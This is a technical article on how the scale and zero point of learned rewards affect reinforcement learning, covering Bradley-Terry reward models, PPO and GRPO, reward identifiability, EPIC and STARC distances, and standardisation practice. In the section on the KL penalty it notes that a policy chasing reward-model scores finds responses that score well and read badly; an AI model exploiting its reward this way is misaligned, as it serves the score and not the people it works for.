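# Scale, offset and normalisation of learned rewards in reinforcement learning

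## Learned rewards and how a policy is trained on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. In chess, the reward can be based on the rules, with a win counting as 1. No comparable rule exists for a helpful answer or a considerate style of driving, so engineers fit a function to human comparisons, ratings or demonstrations and use its scores as the reward. This function is called a learned reward, or a reward model when it scores a language model's response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT, trains language models on these scores.

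Human data provide much more information about how behaviours should rank than about the exact scores they should get. Comparisons, for instance, leave the zero point of the scores undetermined. Training nevertheless uses the exact scores, so replacing every score r with a·r + b, where a is positive, can change the resulting behaviour even though the ranking stays the same. The factor a is the scale of the reward, and the constant b is its offset. Normalisation covers the various ways of deliberately setting the two, before or during training.

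### Policies, rewards and returns

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of taking each action a in each state s. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as a first example. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A run from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory. The return from time t adds up the rewards still to come:

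G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives distant rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Language models are usually trained in a simpler setting. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, the reward model gives one score, and γ is 1, so the return equals the score. A walking robot, by contrast, receives a reward at every step, perhaps a thousand times in an episode, and any constant added to the reward contributes to the return each time.

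### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It gives each item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing the strength as p_i = exp(r_i), where r_i can be any real number, turns this into

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

In the formula, the probability that the judge picks one item over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the judge is equally likely to pick either item. With a gap of 1, the judge has a 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring item, and with a gap of 3, the chance is 95%.

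To fit the model, engineers collect prompts x, each with a response y_c that the judge chose and a response y_r that the judge rejected, and minimise the Bradley-Terry loss

−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

averaged over the data. The function r is normally a language model with one extra linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number.

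The same method works outside text. In the experiments in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. Pairs they declined to compare were left out of the data. The sum of the predicted rewards over each clip replaced r_i and r_j. The paper likens the resulting scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

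### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Sometimes the only data available are recordings of an expert doing the task, rather than comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that the expert's behaviour would maximise and then trains a policy on it. This can be slow because many of the algorithms have to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust their estimate of the reward, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a survey of the field, points out.

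Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, avoids the inner loop. It trains a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner receives reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's, and the two networks train in alternation. If training converges, the discriminator's best output is a probability of 0.5 for every pair. GAIL trains the learner to match how often the expert visits each state. It does not aim to recover the expert's true reward, as *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) stresses, so its reward is the output of a classifier that changes during training.

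Several formulas can turn that output into a reward. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared four of them in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. With D as the probability that a pair came from the expert, three of the four are −log(1 − D), log D, and the sum of the two. The choice of formula fixes the reward's zero point, whatever the demonstrations contain. When the discriminator is undecided about a pair (D = 0.5), the first formula gives a reward of 0.69, the second gives −0.69 and the third gives 0. The first is never negative and the second is never positive.

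The original GAIL paper defines D as the probability that a state-action pair did not come from the expert. Most modern code, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), treats the expert as class 1, which reverses the meaning of D. Combining the reward −log(1 − D) from modern code with the original labels therefore rewards the learner for looking unlike the expert.

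### The policy gradient and the baseline

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of the policy in the direction

g = E[ Σ_t Ψ_t · ∇log π(a_t | s_t) ].

The gradient ∇log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The magnitude of Ψ_t determines how far the parameters move, and a negative Ψ_t reverses the direction, making the action less likely. In the simplest version, Ψ_t is the return.

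That version is noisy, and the usual cure is to subtract a baseline b(s), a number that may depend on the state but not on the action sampled there. The subtraction does not change the expected update. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the extra term is

E[ b(s)·∇log π(a | s) ] = b(s) · Σ_a π(a | s) · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are.

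A constant offset in the reward affects how noisy the gradient estimate is. Suppose a policy with one parameter θ picks between two responses, the first with probability σ(θ), and currently picks each half the time. The responses score 51 and 49. The gradient of log π is +0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second, so a single sample gives a gradient estimate of +25.5 or −24.5. The average is +0.5, but it takes about 2,500 samples to bring the standard error down to 0.5. If a baseline of 50 is subtracted from the scores, either response gives exactly +0.5.

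The natural baseline is the value function V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy. Subtracting it from Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in that state, gives the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Algorithms have to estimate V because it isn't known exactly.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second neural network to predict V, by minimising the squared error between its predictions and the returns the policy actually obtained. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of data without letting the policy run away from the one that had collected it. They worked with the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and maximised the average of

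min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ).

With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the action has become 20% more likely. On seven simulated robotics tasks, this version averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Training without any clip or penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random. When the policy and the value function share a network, the full PPO objective also subtracts the value function's squared error, weighted by c₁. It can also include an entropy bonus, weighted by c₂, that favours policies that keep some randomness.

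For language models the value network is a burden. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to predict a value at every token when the only score arrives at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and computes

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation),

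with both statistics taken over the group. Every token in response i receives the same advantage. The DeepSeekMath run used 64 responses per question.

The group mean includes r_i, so it is not quite independent of the action, but this does little harm. Subtracting the mean reward of the other G − 1 responses instead gives an exactly unbiased estimate. Lambert shows that the result is r_i minus the full group mean, multiplied by the constant G/(G − 1), a difference of under 2% for a group of 64. The baseline argument does not apply to dividing by the standard deviation, which is a separate step.

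### The penalty for straying from the reference policy

A reward model is reliable only on text somewhat like the text it learned from, and a policy that chases its scores for long enough will find responses that score well and read badly. RLHF therefore usually keeps the policy near a reference policy π_ref, the model from which training started. The standard objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ).

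The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence, and the policy that maximises the objective depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β.

Implementations differ in where they apply the penalty. PPO for language models normally subtracts it from the reward at each token, so it affects the value function and the advantage. GRPO as first published adds it to the loss as a separate term (with β = 0.04 in the DeepSeekMath run), which keeps it out of the standardised advantage. Some recent work omits the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to do mathematics with tools and takes its reward from a rule-based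 check of the answer. Lambert reports that many reasoning runs also omit it.

### One ranking, two sets of numbers

Suppose two reward models rank every pair of responses identically, but the first gives scores from −0.2 to 0.2 and the second from 40 to 60. In the simplest case, the second model's score is the first's multiplied by 50, plus 50. The two models have the same accuracy, the share of pairs ordered correctly, which is the usual measure of a reward model. An engineer then uses each model in the same PPO code, with the same β and without rescaling or shifting the scores.

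Real reward models differ in the scale and offset of their scores. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark that recorded models' raw scores, notes that these should ideally be close to normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but usually are not. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. One of the smaller models gave "LOVE" 4.56 and its least favoured tokens less than −9.6, a range far from symmetrical about zero. *RewardVerse* (2026) found that most of the six video reward models it examined either compressed their scores into a narrow band or shifted them away from the human ratings.

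Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce, however accurately it ranks them. Their lower bound on the time needed for a fixed improvement scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported its implications. Multiplying scores by 50 multiplies their variance by 2,500 without separating the responses any better, so the researchers normalised the scores before comparing reward models in those experiments.

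GRPO's standardisation would give the two models in the example identical advantages. In the PPO code, the raw numbers can enter in several places:

- The KL penalty has a fixed price β, in units of reward.
- The value network has to learn to predict returns of whatever size the reward model produces, and its loss squares the errors.
- PPO's clip on the probability ratio has no units, but other clips do. The sample code in Lambert's book can hold each new value prediction within 0.2 of the old one, and some implementations cut off rewards above a threshold.
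- Fixed bonuses and penalties, such as the entropy bonus or a deduction for overlong responses, keep their size when the reward changes its own.
- When a designer adds the learned reward to other rewards, its spread helps to decide how much it counts in the sum.

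## Finding out which parts of a reward score carry information

Some features of a reward model's scores come from the human data, and others come from accidents of training. To tell them apart, one can change the scores systematically, for instance by adding 10 to all of them, and calculate how probable the human data are under the new scores. If the probability is exactly the same, the data don't determine the feature that was changed, and more data of the same kind won't either.

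### Each prompt has its own offset

Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt x alone, and let r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r,

r'(x, y_c) − r'(x, y_r) = [r(x, y_c) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_r) + c(x)] = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so r and r' have the same loss on every pair.

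The function c(x) is a per-prompt offset, which could be +5 for one prompt and −300 for the next. Comparisons therefore leave one constant undetermined for every prompt, rather than a single offset b for the whole model. Measuring accuracy doesn't determine the offset either, because accuracy also depends only on differences within a prompt.

Ratings, however, do constrain the offset c(x), as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*. If annotators give each response a rating h and the reward model learns to predict it, the squared error (r(x, y) + c(x) − h)² depends on c(x), so training pulls the average score on each prompt towards the average rating on that prompt.

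The offset does not affect which of several responses to one prompt scores highest. In the single-response setting, it also does not affect the expected policy gradient, for the same reason that a baseline does not. It does matter when someone pools responses to many prompts and keeps those that score above a threshold.

### Scale depends on how consistent the judges are

Suppose two responses differ in quality by Δu, and judges pick the better one with probability σ(κ·Δu). The inverse temperature κ measures how consistently they follow differences in quality. At κ = 0 they pick at random, and as κ grows they almost never err. The Bradley-Terry model has no κ in it. It fits σ(Δr) to the same choices, so with enough data the learned gap is Δr = κ·Δu. In terms of the share p of judges who pick the better response,

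Δr = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

Suppose two panels judge the same pair of responses. In the first panel, 75% of the judges pick the better response, which gives a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. In the second, 90% do, which gives a gap of ln 9, or about 2.20. The gap doubles even though the difference in quality is the same. No number of comparisons can show whether a larger gap comes from more consistent judges or a larger difference in quality, because doubling κ and halving every difference in quality leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Replacing casual annotators with careful ones may therefore produce a reward model with larger scores, which makes the KL penalty weaker relative to the reward at the same β.

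Judges' consistency can also vary with the subject. If, for the same difference in quality, judges agree 90% of the time about code and 75% about poems, the scores will spread twice as widely on the code prompts as on the poetry prompts. Multiplying all the scores by one factor can't correct that.

The formula for Δr assumes that many judges see each pair. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that real datasets typically have only one comparison per pair. The observed share is then 100% or 0%, and the formula gives an infinite gap. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) explains why reward models still produce finite scores. A neural network gives similar scores to similar responses, and this smoothness, along with any regularisation, limits the gaps. The scale of a real reward model therefore depends on its architecture and training settings as well as its judges.

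Even with repeated judgements, choice rates are a poor measure of large differences. Almost everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. Both choice rates are close to 100%, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the two improvements equal importance, as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* argues.

The gaps between scores carry some information. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on simulated judges whose true utilities they knew, measuring the correlation between the true and learned gap sizes. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training on 50 comparisons reached about 0.5. Their own method also ranks the comparisons by how strong each preference seems to be, using simulated response times (people tend to decide faster when the preference is strong), and reached 0.56 to 0.68. Real response times did not help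 on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between texts, perhaps because the annotators were also writing justifications. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair worked better as a measure of strength and raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3 percentage points.

### What each kind of data can determine

Agents that act over many steps have a further freedom in their rewards, called potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γ·Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from a state s to a state s'. Over a trajectory that starts in s₀, the additions to the return are

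[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

When the shaping terms are summed along a trajectory, all the potentials cancel except the first. Every trajectory from s₀ therefore loses the same amount of return, so the ranking of policies stays the same, even though the rewards for individual steps may be very different.

Constant offsets and per-prompt offsets are both special cases of potential-based shaping. If episodes run forever, adding a constant b to every reward is the same as shaping with Φ = b/(γ − 1) in all states. If episodes can end, the potential of the final state has to be zero, so adding a constant may change behaviour. When a language model gives one response and stops, the state after the response is final, so shaping adds −Φ(x) to the score, which is an offset that depends only on the prompt x.

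A second freedom arises when the outcome of an action is random and the reward depends on which state the agent reaches. Raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another leaves the agent's expected return unchanged as long as the average reward for the action stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this S'-redistribution. They worked out what each kind of data would leave undetermined even in unlimited supply, assuming people produce the data the way the learning algorithm supposes. The table gives the main results. The rewards for steps that can never occur stay undetermined in every row.

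| Data | What else stays undetermined | Is the scale known? | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | At least the scale; in some environments, anything that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | No | Not always |
| Boltzmann comparisons of clips, κ known | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories, κ known | Shaping with one potential shared by all starting states | Yes | Yes |
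| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The scale, and shaping with one potential shared by all starting states | No | Yes |
| Optimal demonstrations | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal | No | Yes, if they include every optimal action |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, κ known | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution | Yes | Yes |

Boltzmann comparisons are the noisy choices of the Bradley-Terry model, with κ included. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(κ·A(s, a)), where A is the advantage under the optimal policy, so mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. An optimal demonstrator makes no mistakes, so its choices don't reveal how bad the other actions would have been.

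The result in the second row relies on comparisons between clips of different lengths, including a one-step clip against an empty clip, whose return is zero. If judges prefer the single step with probability p, its reward must be (1/κ)·ln( p / (1 − p) ), which also determines the offset. The result does not hold in practice because nobody asks annotators to compare a step with nothing. When both clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward changes both sums equally, so the comparison cannot determine the offset.

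### Why noise helps, and when it misleads

Noisy judges reveal more than perfect ones because the frequency of their mistakes measures the gap in value between two outcomes. Suppose three outcomes A, B and C are worth 10, 1 and 0 to someone. A perfect judge always ranks them A, B, C, and would do the same if B were worth 9. A noisy judge with κ = 1 would pick B over C 73% of the time in the first case and about 99.99% of the time in the second.

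The size of the gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. If a coin toss between A and C is worth 5 on average, the person should choose it over a certain B when B is worth 1, but not when B is worth 9. Noiseless comparisons are therefore not always enough to find an optimal policy. Choices between lotteries depend on the size of these gaps, so they can be used to work out everything about the outcomes' values except the scale and the offset.

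Perfect judges can sometimes reveal the relative sizes of rewards too. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. One step of the second action has the same discounted return as two steps of the first, so a judge who calls them equal reveals the ratio of the two rewards.

All of this information comes from the assumed link between the size of a gap and how often judges make mistakes. If judges slip 10% of the time however large the gap, say because they press the wrong button, they pick A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 90% each. From the first two figures, the Bradley-Terry model would put A above C by 2·ln 9, or about 4.39, and predict that 98.8% of judges prefer A. The true figure is 90%, so no set of scores fits all three figures, and the fitted gaps depend on the slip rate and the mix of pairs in the data,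 not on how much better A is. Human judges are presumably somewhere between this and the Boltzmann model. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* reports experimental evidence against the Bradley-Terry assumption, in which fitted scores poorly predicted people's direct statements of value.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, how wrong a learning algorithm's model of the demonstrator can be while the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly. If the algorithm assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and uses the wrong κ, the parameter for the demonstrator's consistency, the learned reward is multiplied by a positive factor and the ranking stays correct. No other error in the model is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. Rescaling can therefore correct a wrong guess about consistency, provided that the demonstrator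 is equally consistent everywhere, but not a wrong guess about the form of the mistakes.

### When scores are comparable across prompts

For a fixed set of items, the Bradley-Terry model determines all the scores up to a single constant if a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. Preference data for language models have no such chains between prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues apply this to whole domains, noting that if annotators compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

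One remedy is to collect the missing comparisons between responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes a theoretical case for this. Such pairs differ more in quality on average, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. It is less clear how annotators should compare responses to unrelated tasks, such as a decent sonnet and a decent sorting function.

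A quantity that the loss leaves free may still be informative, because networks generalise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by using reward models to select data. They took 378 prompts, each with four responses, from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored all the responses with each of six reward models and kept each model's top 30%, regardless of prompt. The selected responses' average ratings ranged from 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection.

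The researchers then removed most of the per-prompt offset. For each prompt, two small language models wrote twelve reference responses, and the researchers subtracted the average score of these responses from the scores of the four candidates. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained on pairwise comparisons, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points. So the offset carried useful information even in models whose training loss did not constrain it. This is probably because the features that mark a good response within one prompt also appear when all the responses to a prompt are good. However, the subtraction does not remove the offset cleanly, since the average also depends on how well the small models answered each prompt.

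Other results from the same study give less support for reading the scores as absolute grades. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset, people's average ratings varied between prompts by little more than chance would produce, yet differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. For five of the six models, a score threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

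Training on ratings can make a reward model's average score for each prompt useful for selecting responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with the correct average rating for each prompt, with averages shuffled between prompts, or with no target for the average. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained on correct averages selected responses rated 0.11 to 0.12 points higher than those the other two groups selected. The models with no target for the average had the best accuracy within prompts, 76.1% against 75.3%, but still selected worse responses. A preliminary test found no difference between language models fine-tuned on responses selected using raw scores and those fine-tuned on responses selected using centred scores, so it is still unclear whether better selection has practical value.

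### Comparing two rewards fairly

The freedoms described so far make it hard to tell whether two reward functions agree. Subtracting one from the other does not help, because the difference can be arbitrarily large between a reward and its double, which rank all policies identically, and very small between a tiny reward and its negative, which rank them in opposite orders. Training a policy on each reward and comparing the results is slow, and a bad policy might result from poor training rather than from the reward.

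Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a direct measure, the equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC). It first replaces each reward R with a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S') ].

Here S and S' are random states and A is a random action, drawn from distributions the user chooses. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding an offset does not change ρ. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

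In a small example, an agent moves freely between a hall and a library, with γ = 0.5. Reward R₁ gives 1 for each step that ends in the library, and reward R₂ gives 20 for each step that starts there. The averages weight all states and actions equally.

| Step | R₁ | R₂ | Canonical R₁ | Canonical R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Hall to library | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Library to hall | 0 | 20 | −0.5 | −5 |
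| Library to library | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 5 |

The raw columns have a correlation of exactly 0, which would give a distance of 0.71. The canonical columns differ only by a factor of 10, so their correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0. A distance of 0 is correct because R₂ is 10 times R₁, plus shaping with a potential of 0 in the hall and −20 in the library, and the agent does best under both rewards by staying in the library.

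Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret, meaning the true return lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. The limit is 16K·‖R‖₂·D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward, and K grows when the chosen transitions cover the policies' behaviour badly. The factor ‖R‖₂ is a weakness because shaping can make a reward arbitrarily large without changing how much any policy gains over another, which makes the limit too loose to be informative.

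In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) addressed this with a family of distances named for standardised reward comparison. A STARC distance puts each reward in a canonical form by removing S'-redistribution as well as shaping, divides it by its own size, and measures how far apart the results are. One way to get the canonical form is to fix any policy π, calculate its value function V under R, and average R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S') over the states S' that the action can lead to. With a policy that picks rooms at random, this gives the same canonical columns as in the table. Dividing the columns by their sizes, 1 and 10, makes them identical.

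For a language model that gives a single response, V(x) is the average score of π's responses to the prompt x, so the canonical reward is the score minus that average. GRPO's advantage starts with the same subtraction, but GRPO then divides by a separate number for each prompt, while STARC divides by one number for the whole reward function.

A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a share of the range of returns that policies can achieve. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved this for finite environments and showed that EPIC gives no such guarantee. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for STARC and 0.778 for EPIC when both used the Euclidean norm. Summing absolute values instead raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while a version of EPIC based on the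 largest single value had a correlation of only 0.052.

Estimates in larger environments are rougher. In a simulated robot-arm task, the STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but sampling noise raised the estimate to 0.90. The estimate for the reward's exact opposite was 1.71, so the candidates were still in the right order. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes a different practical problem with EPIC, whose averages include transitions unlike any in the training data, where a learned reward may be inaccurate.

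### Using a reward in a different environment

A reward can produce perfect behaviour where it was learned and fail elsewhere. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned that C is better than B. As long as the agent can reach A, nobody will notice the error. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

Skalse and colleagues proved a much stronger result, their Theorem 4.2, which relies on S'-redistribution: changing the rewards for individual outcomes while keeping their average the same. For example, suppose a robot on an icy path slips left half the time and right half the time, and the true reward is 1 either way. A learned reward of 101 for left and −99 for right has the same average, so demonstrations on this path cannot rule it out. If the robot moves to a path where it slips left 60% of the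 time, the true average is still 1, but the learned average is 0.6·101 − 0.4·99 = 21. If it slips left 40% of the time, the learned average is −19.

The error can be arbitrarily large. The learned reward must have the right average under the training probabilities, and we can also require it to have any chosen average under the new ones. These requirements are two linear equations in the rewards for the possible outcomes, and they always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. The theorem is therefore that, for any state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed and any chosen value, some reward fits the training data perfectly and has that expected value under the new probabilities. Normalisation can't correct these errors because they can differ from one action to the next, while a scale and an offset change all the scores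 by the same rule.

The result assumes that the reward may vary with the successor state, the state the agent reaches after acting. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, S'-redistribution disappears and the theorem no longer applies. Many algorithms restrict the reward this way. The restriction is safe only if what people want also doesn't depend on the successor state, but someone who asks a robot to carry a cup will probably care whether it arrives upright. The restriction matters less in ordinary text generation, because adding a given token to a text always leads to the same next state.

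Changing the discount factor causes similar trouble, even with the dynamics unchanged. Shaping that is harmless at γ₁ can be rewritten for a new discount factor γ₂ as

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)·Φ(s').

The part in brackets is harmless at γ₂. The remainder is an extra reward for reaching s', which can be any function of s' because Φ can be. Skalse and Abate proved that if the dynamics change at all, or if the discount factor changes in a non-trivial environment, two rewards that fit the same demonstrations equally well can be as far apart as the STARC distance allows.

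These worst cases show that bad rewards can fit the data, but a network biased towards smooth functions may be unlikely to learn 101 and −99 when 1 and 1 fit equally well. Under the training dynamics, STARC treats the two icy-path rewards as identical, which is correct if the dynamics stay the same. EPIC treats them as different, and its limit on regret still holds when the dynamics change, so it is the more cautious measure for a reward that will be used in a new environment. It requires the true reward, or a good stand-in, for comparison. Where neither is available, Skalse and colleagues suggest learning from data gathered in several environments, since a redistribution that is hidden under one set of probabilities will usually be detectable under another.

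## Setting the zero point and spread before training starts

Comparisons do not determine a reward model's zero point, and the model's reward scale depends on the judges and the training settings. An engineer can set both before policy training starts. The usual method is to standardise the rewards on a reference set, which is a fixed collection of prompts and responses whose scores define zero and the size of one unit.

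### The procedure

The engineer picks prompts like those the policy will see in training, and a source of responses, such as the reference policy or human writers. The finished reward model scores every response. The engineer computes the mean μ and the standard deviation s of these scores, freezes both numbers, and from then on replaces each score r with

r' = (r − μ) / s.

If the reference set has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a response that scores 65 receives a reward of 1.5.

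The final linear layer of a reward model computes r = w·h + b₀ from the network's internal state h. Replacing w with w/s and b₀ with (b₀ − μ)/s makes the model output r' = (r − μ)/s directly, so no separate correction is needed later. The value of s is still worth recording, because anyone converting gaps in r' back into Bradley-Terry probabilities must first multiply them by s.

The number of prompts affects the accuracy of μ more than the number of responses to each prompt. Suppose the average score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, and scores for responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5. With n prompts and m responses to each, the standard error of μ is √((9 + 0.25/m)/n). A thousand prompts with one response each give a standard error of 0.10, while a hundred prompts with ten responses each give 0.30 for the same amount of scoring. But the engineer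 needs at least two responses per prompt to measure the within-prompt spread.

### What a score of zero means

When the reference set consists of samples from the reference policy, zero is the model's average score at the start of training. The logged average reward therefore starts near zero, and any rise is progress since then. When the set consists of human-written answers, zero is the average score of those answers, and the policy's average reward crosses zero once its answers score as high on average as the human ones.

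Both of these are averages over all prompts, so they leave the per-prompt offsets in place. Subtracting either the score of a reference answer to the same prompt or the average score of several sampled responses to it removes the offset. With a reference answer, σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) ) is the probability under the Bradley-Terry model that a judge prefers the response to the reference answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a per-prompt shift that gives every prompt a mean reward of about zero, and recommends it for keeping training stable across prompts.

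Suppose there are only two prompts, a trivia question and a request for a poem. The reference policy's samples average 6 on the question and −2 on the poem. The human answers score 7 and −1. A new response to the question scores 6.5, and a new poem scores −1.5.

| Zero point | New answer to the question | New poem |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| Average of all reference-policy samples (2) | 4.5 | −3.5 |
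| Average of all human answers (3) | 3.5 | −4.5 |
| Reference-policy average on the same prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Human answer to the same prompt | −0.5 | −0.5 |

On both prompts, the new response is slightly better than the reference policy's usual responses and slightly worse than the human one, but only the last two rows show this. The −0.5 in the last row means about 38% of judges would prefer the new response to the human one.

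Subtracting a reference answer's score requires a reference answer for every prompt, and an unusually bad one raises all the scores on its prompt. The subtraction can also discard useful information, since per-prompt offsets helped select good responses in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments.

For a model that gives a single response, each of these zero points acts as a baseline and leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. The choice still affects how noisy the gradient estimates are and what the value network has to learn first. It also changes the effect of any operation tied to a fixed score, such as a clip or a sigmoid of the centred reward.

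### How the practice developed

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) normalised the learned reward to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, explaining that the data did not determine the reward's offset. The standard deviation was 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari games. The smaller value let the researchers keep the settings they used with the games' real rewards, including an entropy bonus of 0.01. At a standard deviation of 1, the same bonus would have been 20 times weaker relative to the reward.

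Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought this step to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They standardised the reward model's output to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference policy, a version of GPT-2. They said they did this to keep the scale consistent across training, which mattered because in some experiments they replaced the reward model many times during a run.

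A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set the zero point using human writing instead of the model's own samples. It trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and shifted the reward scores so that summaries written by the posts' authors averaged 0. It doesn't mention dividing the scores by their standard deviation. The paper's human evaluations give a sense of the units. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the authors' in 61% of comparisons, and those from a supervised model ten times its size in 43%. If every comparison had exactly these odds, the two models' average scores would be about 0.45 and −0.28.

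The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), kept human-written text as the zero point by adding a bias to the reward model before reinforcement learning, so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average reward of 0.

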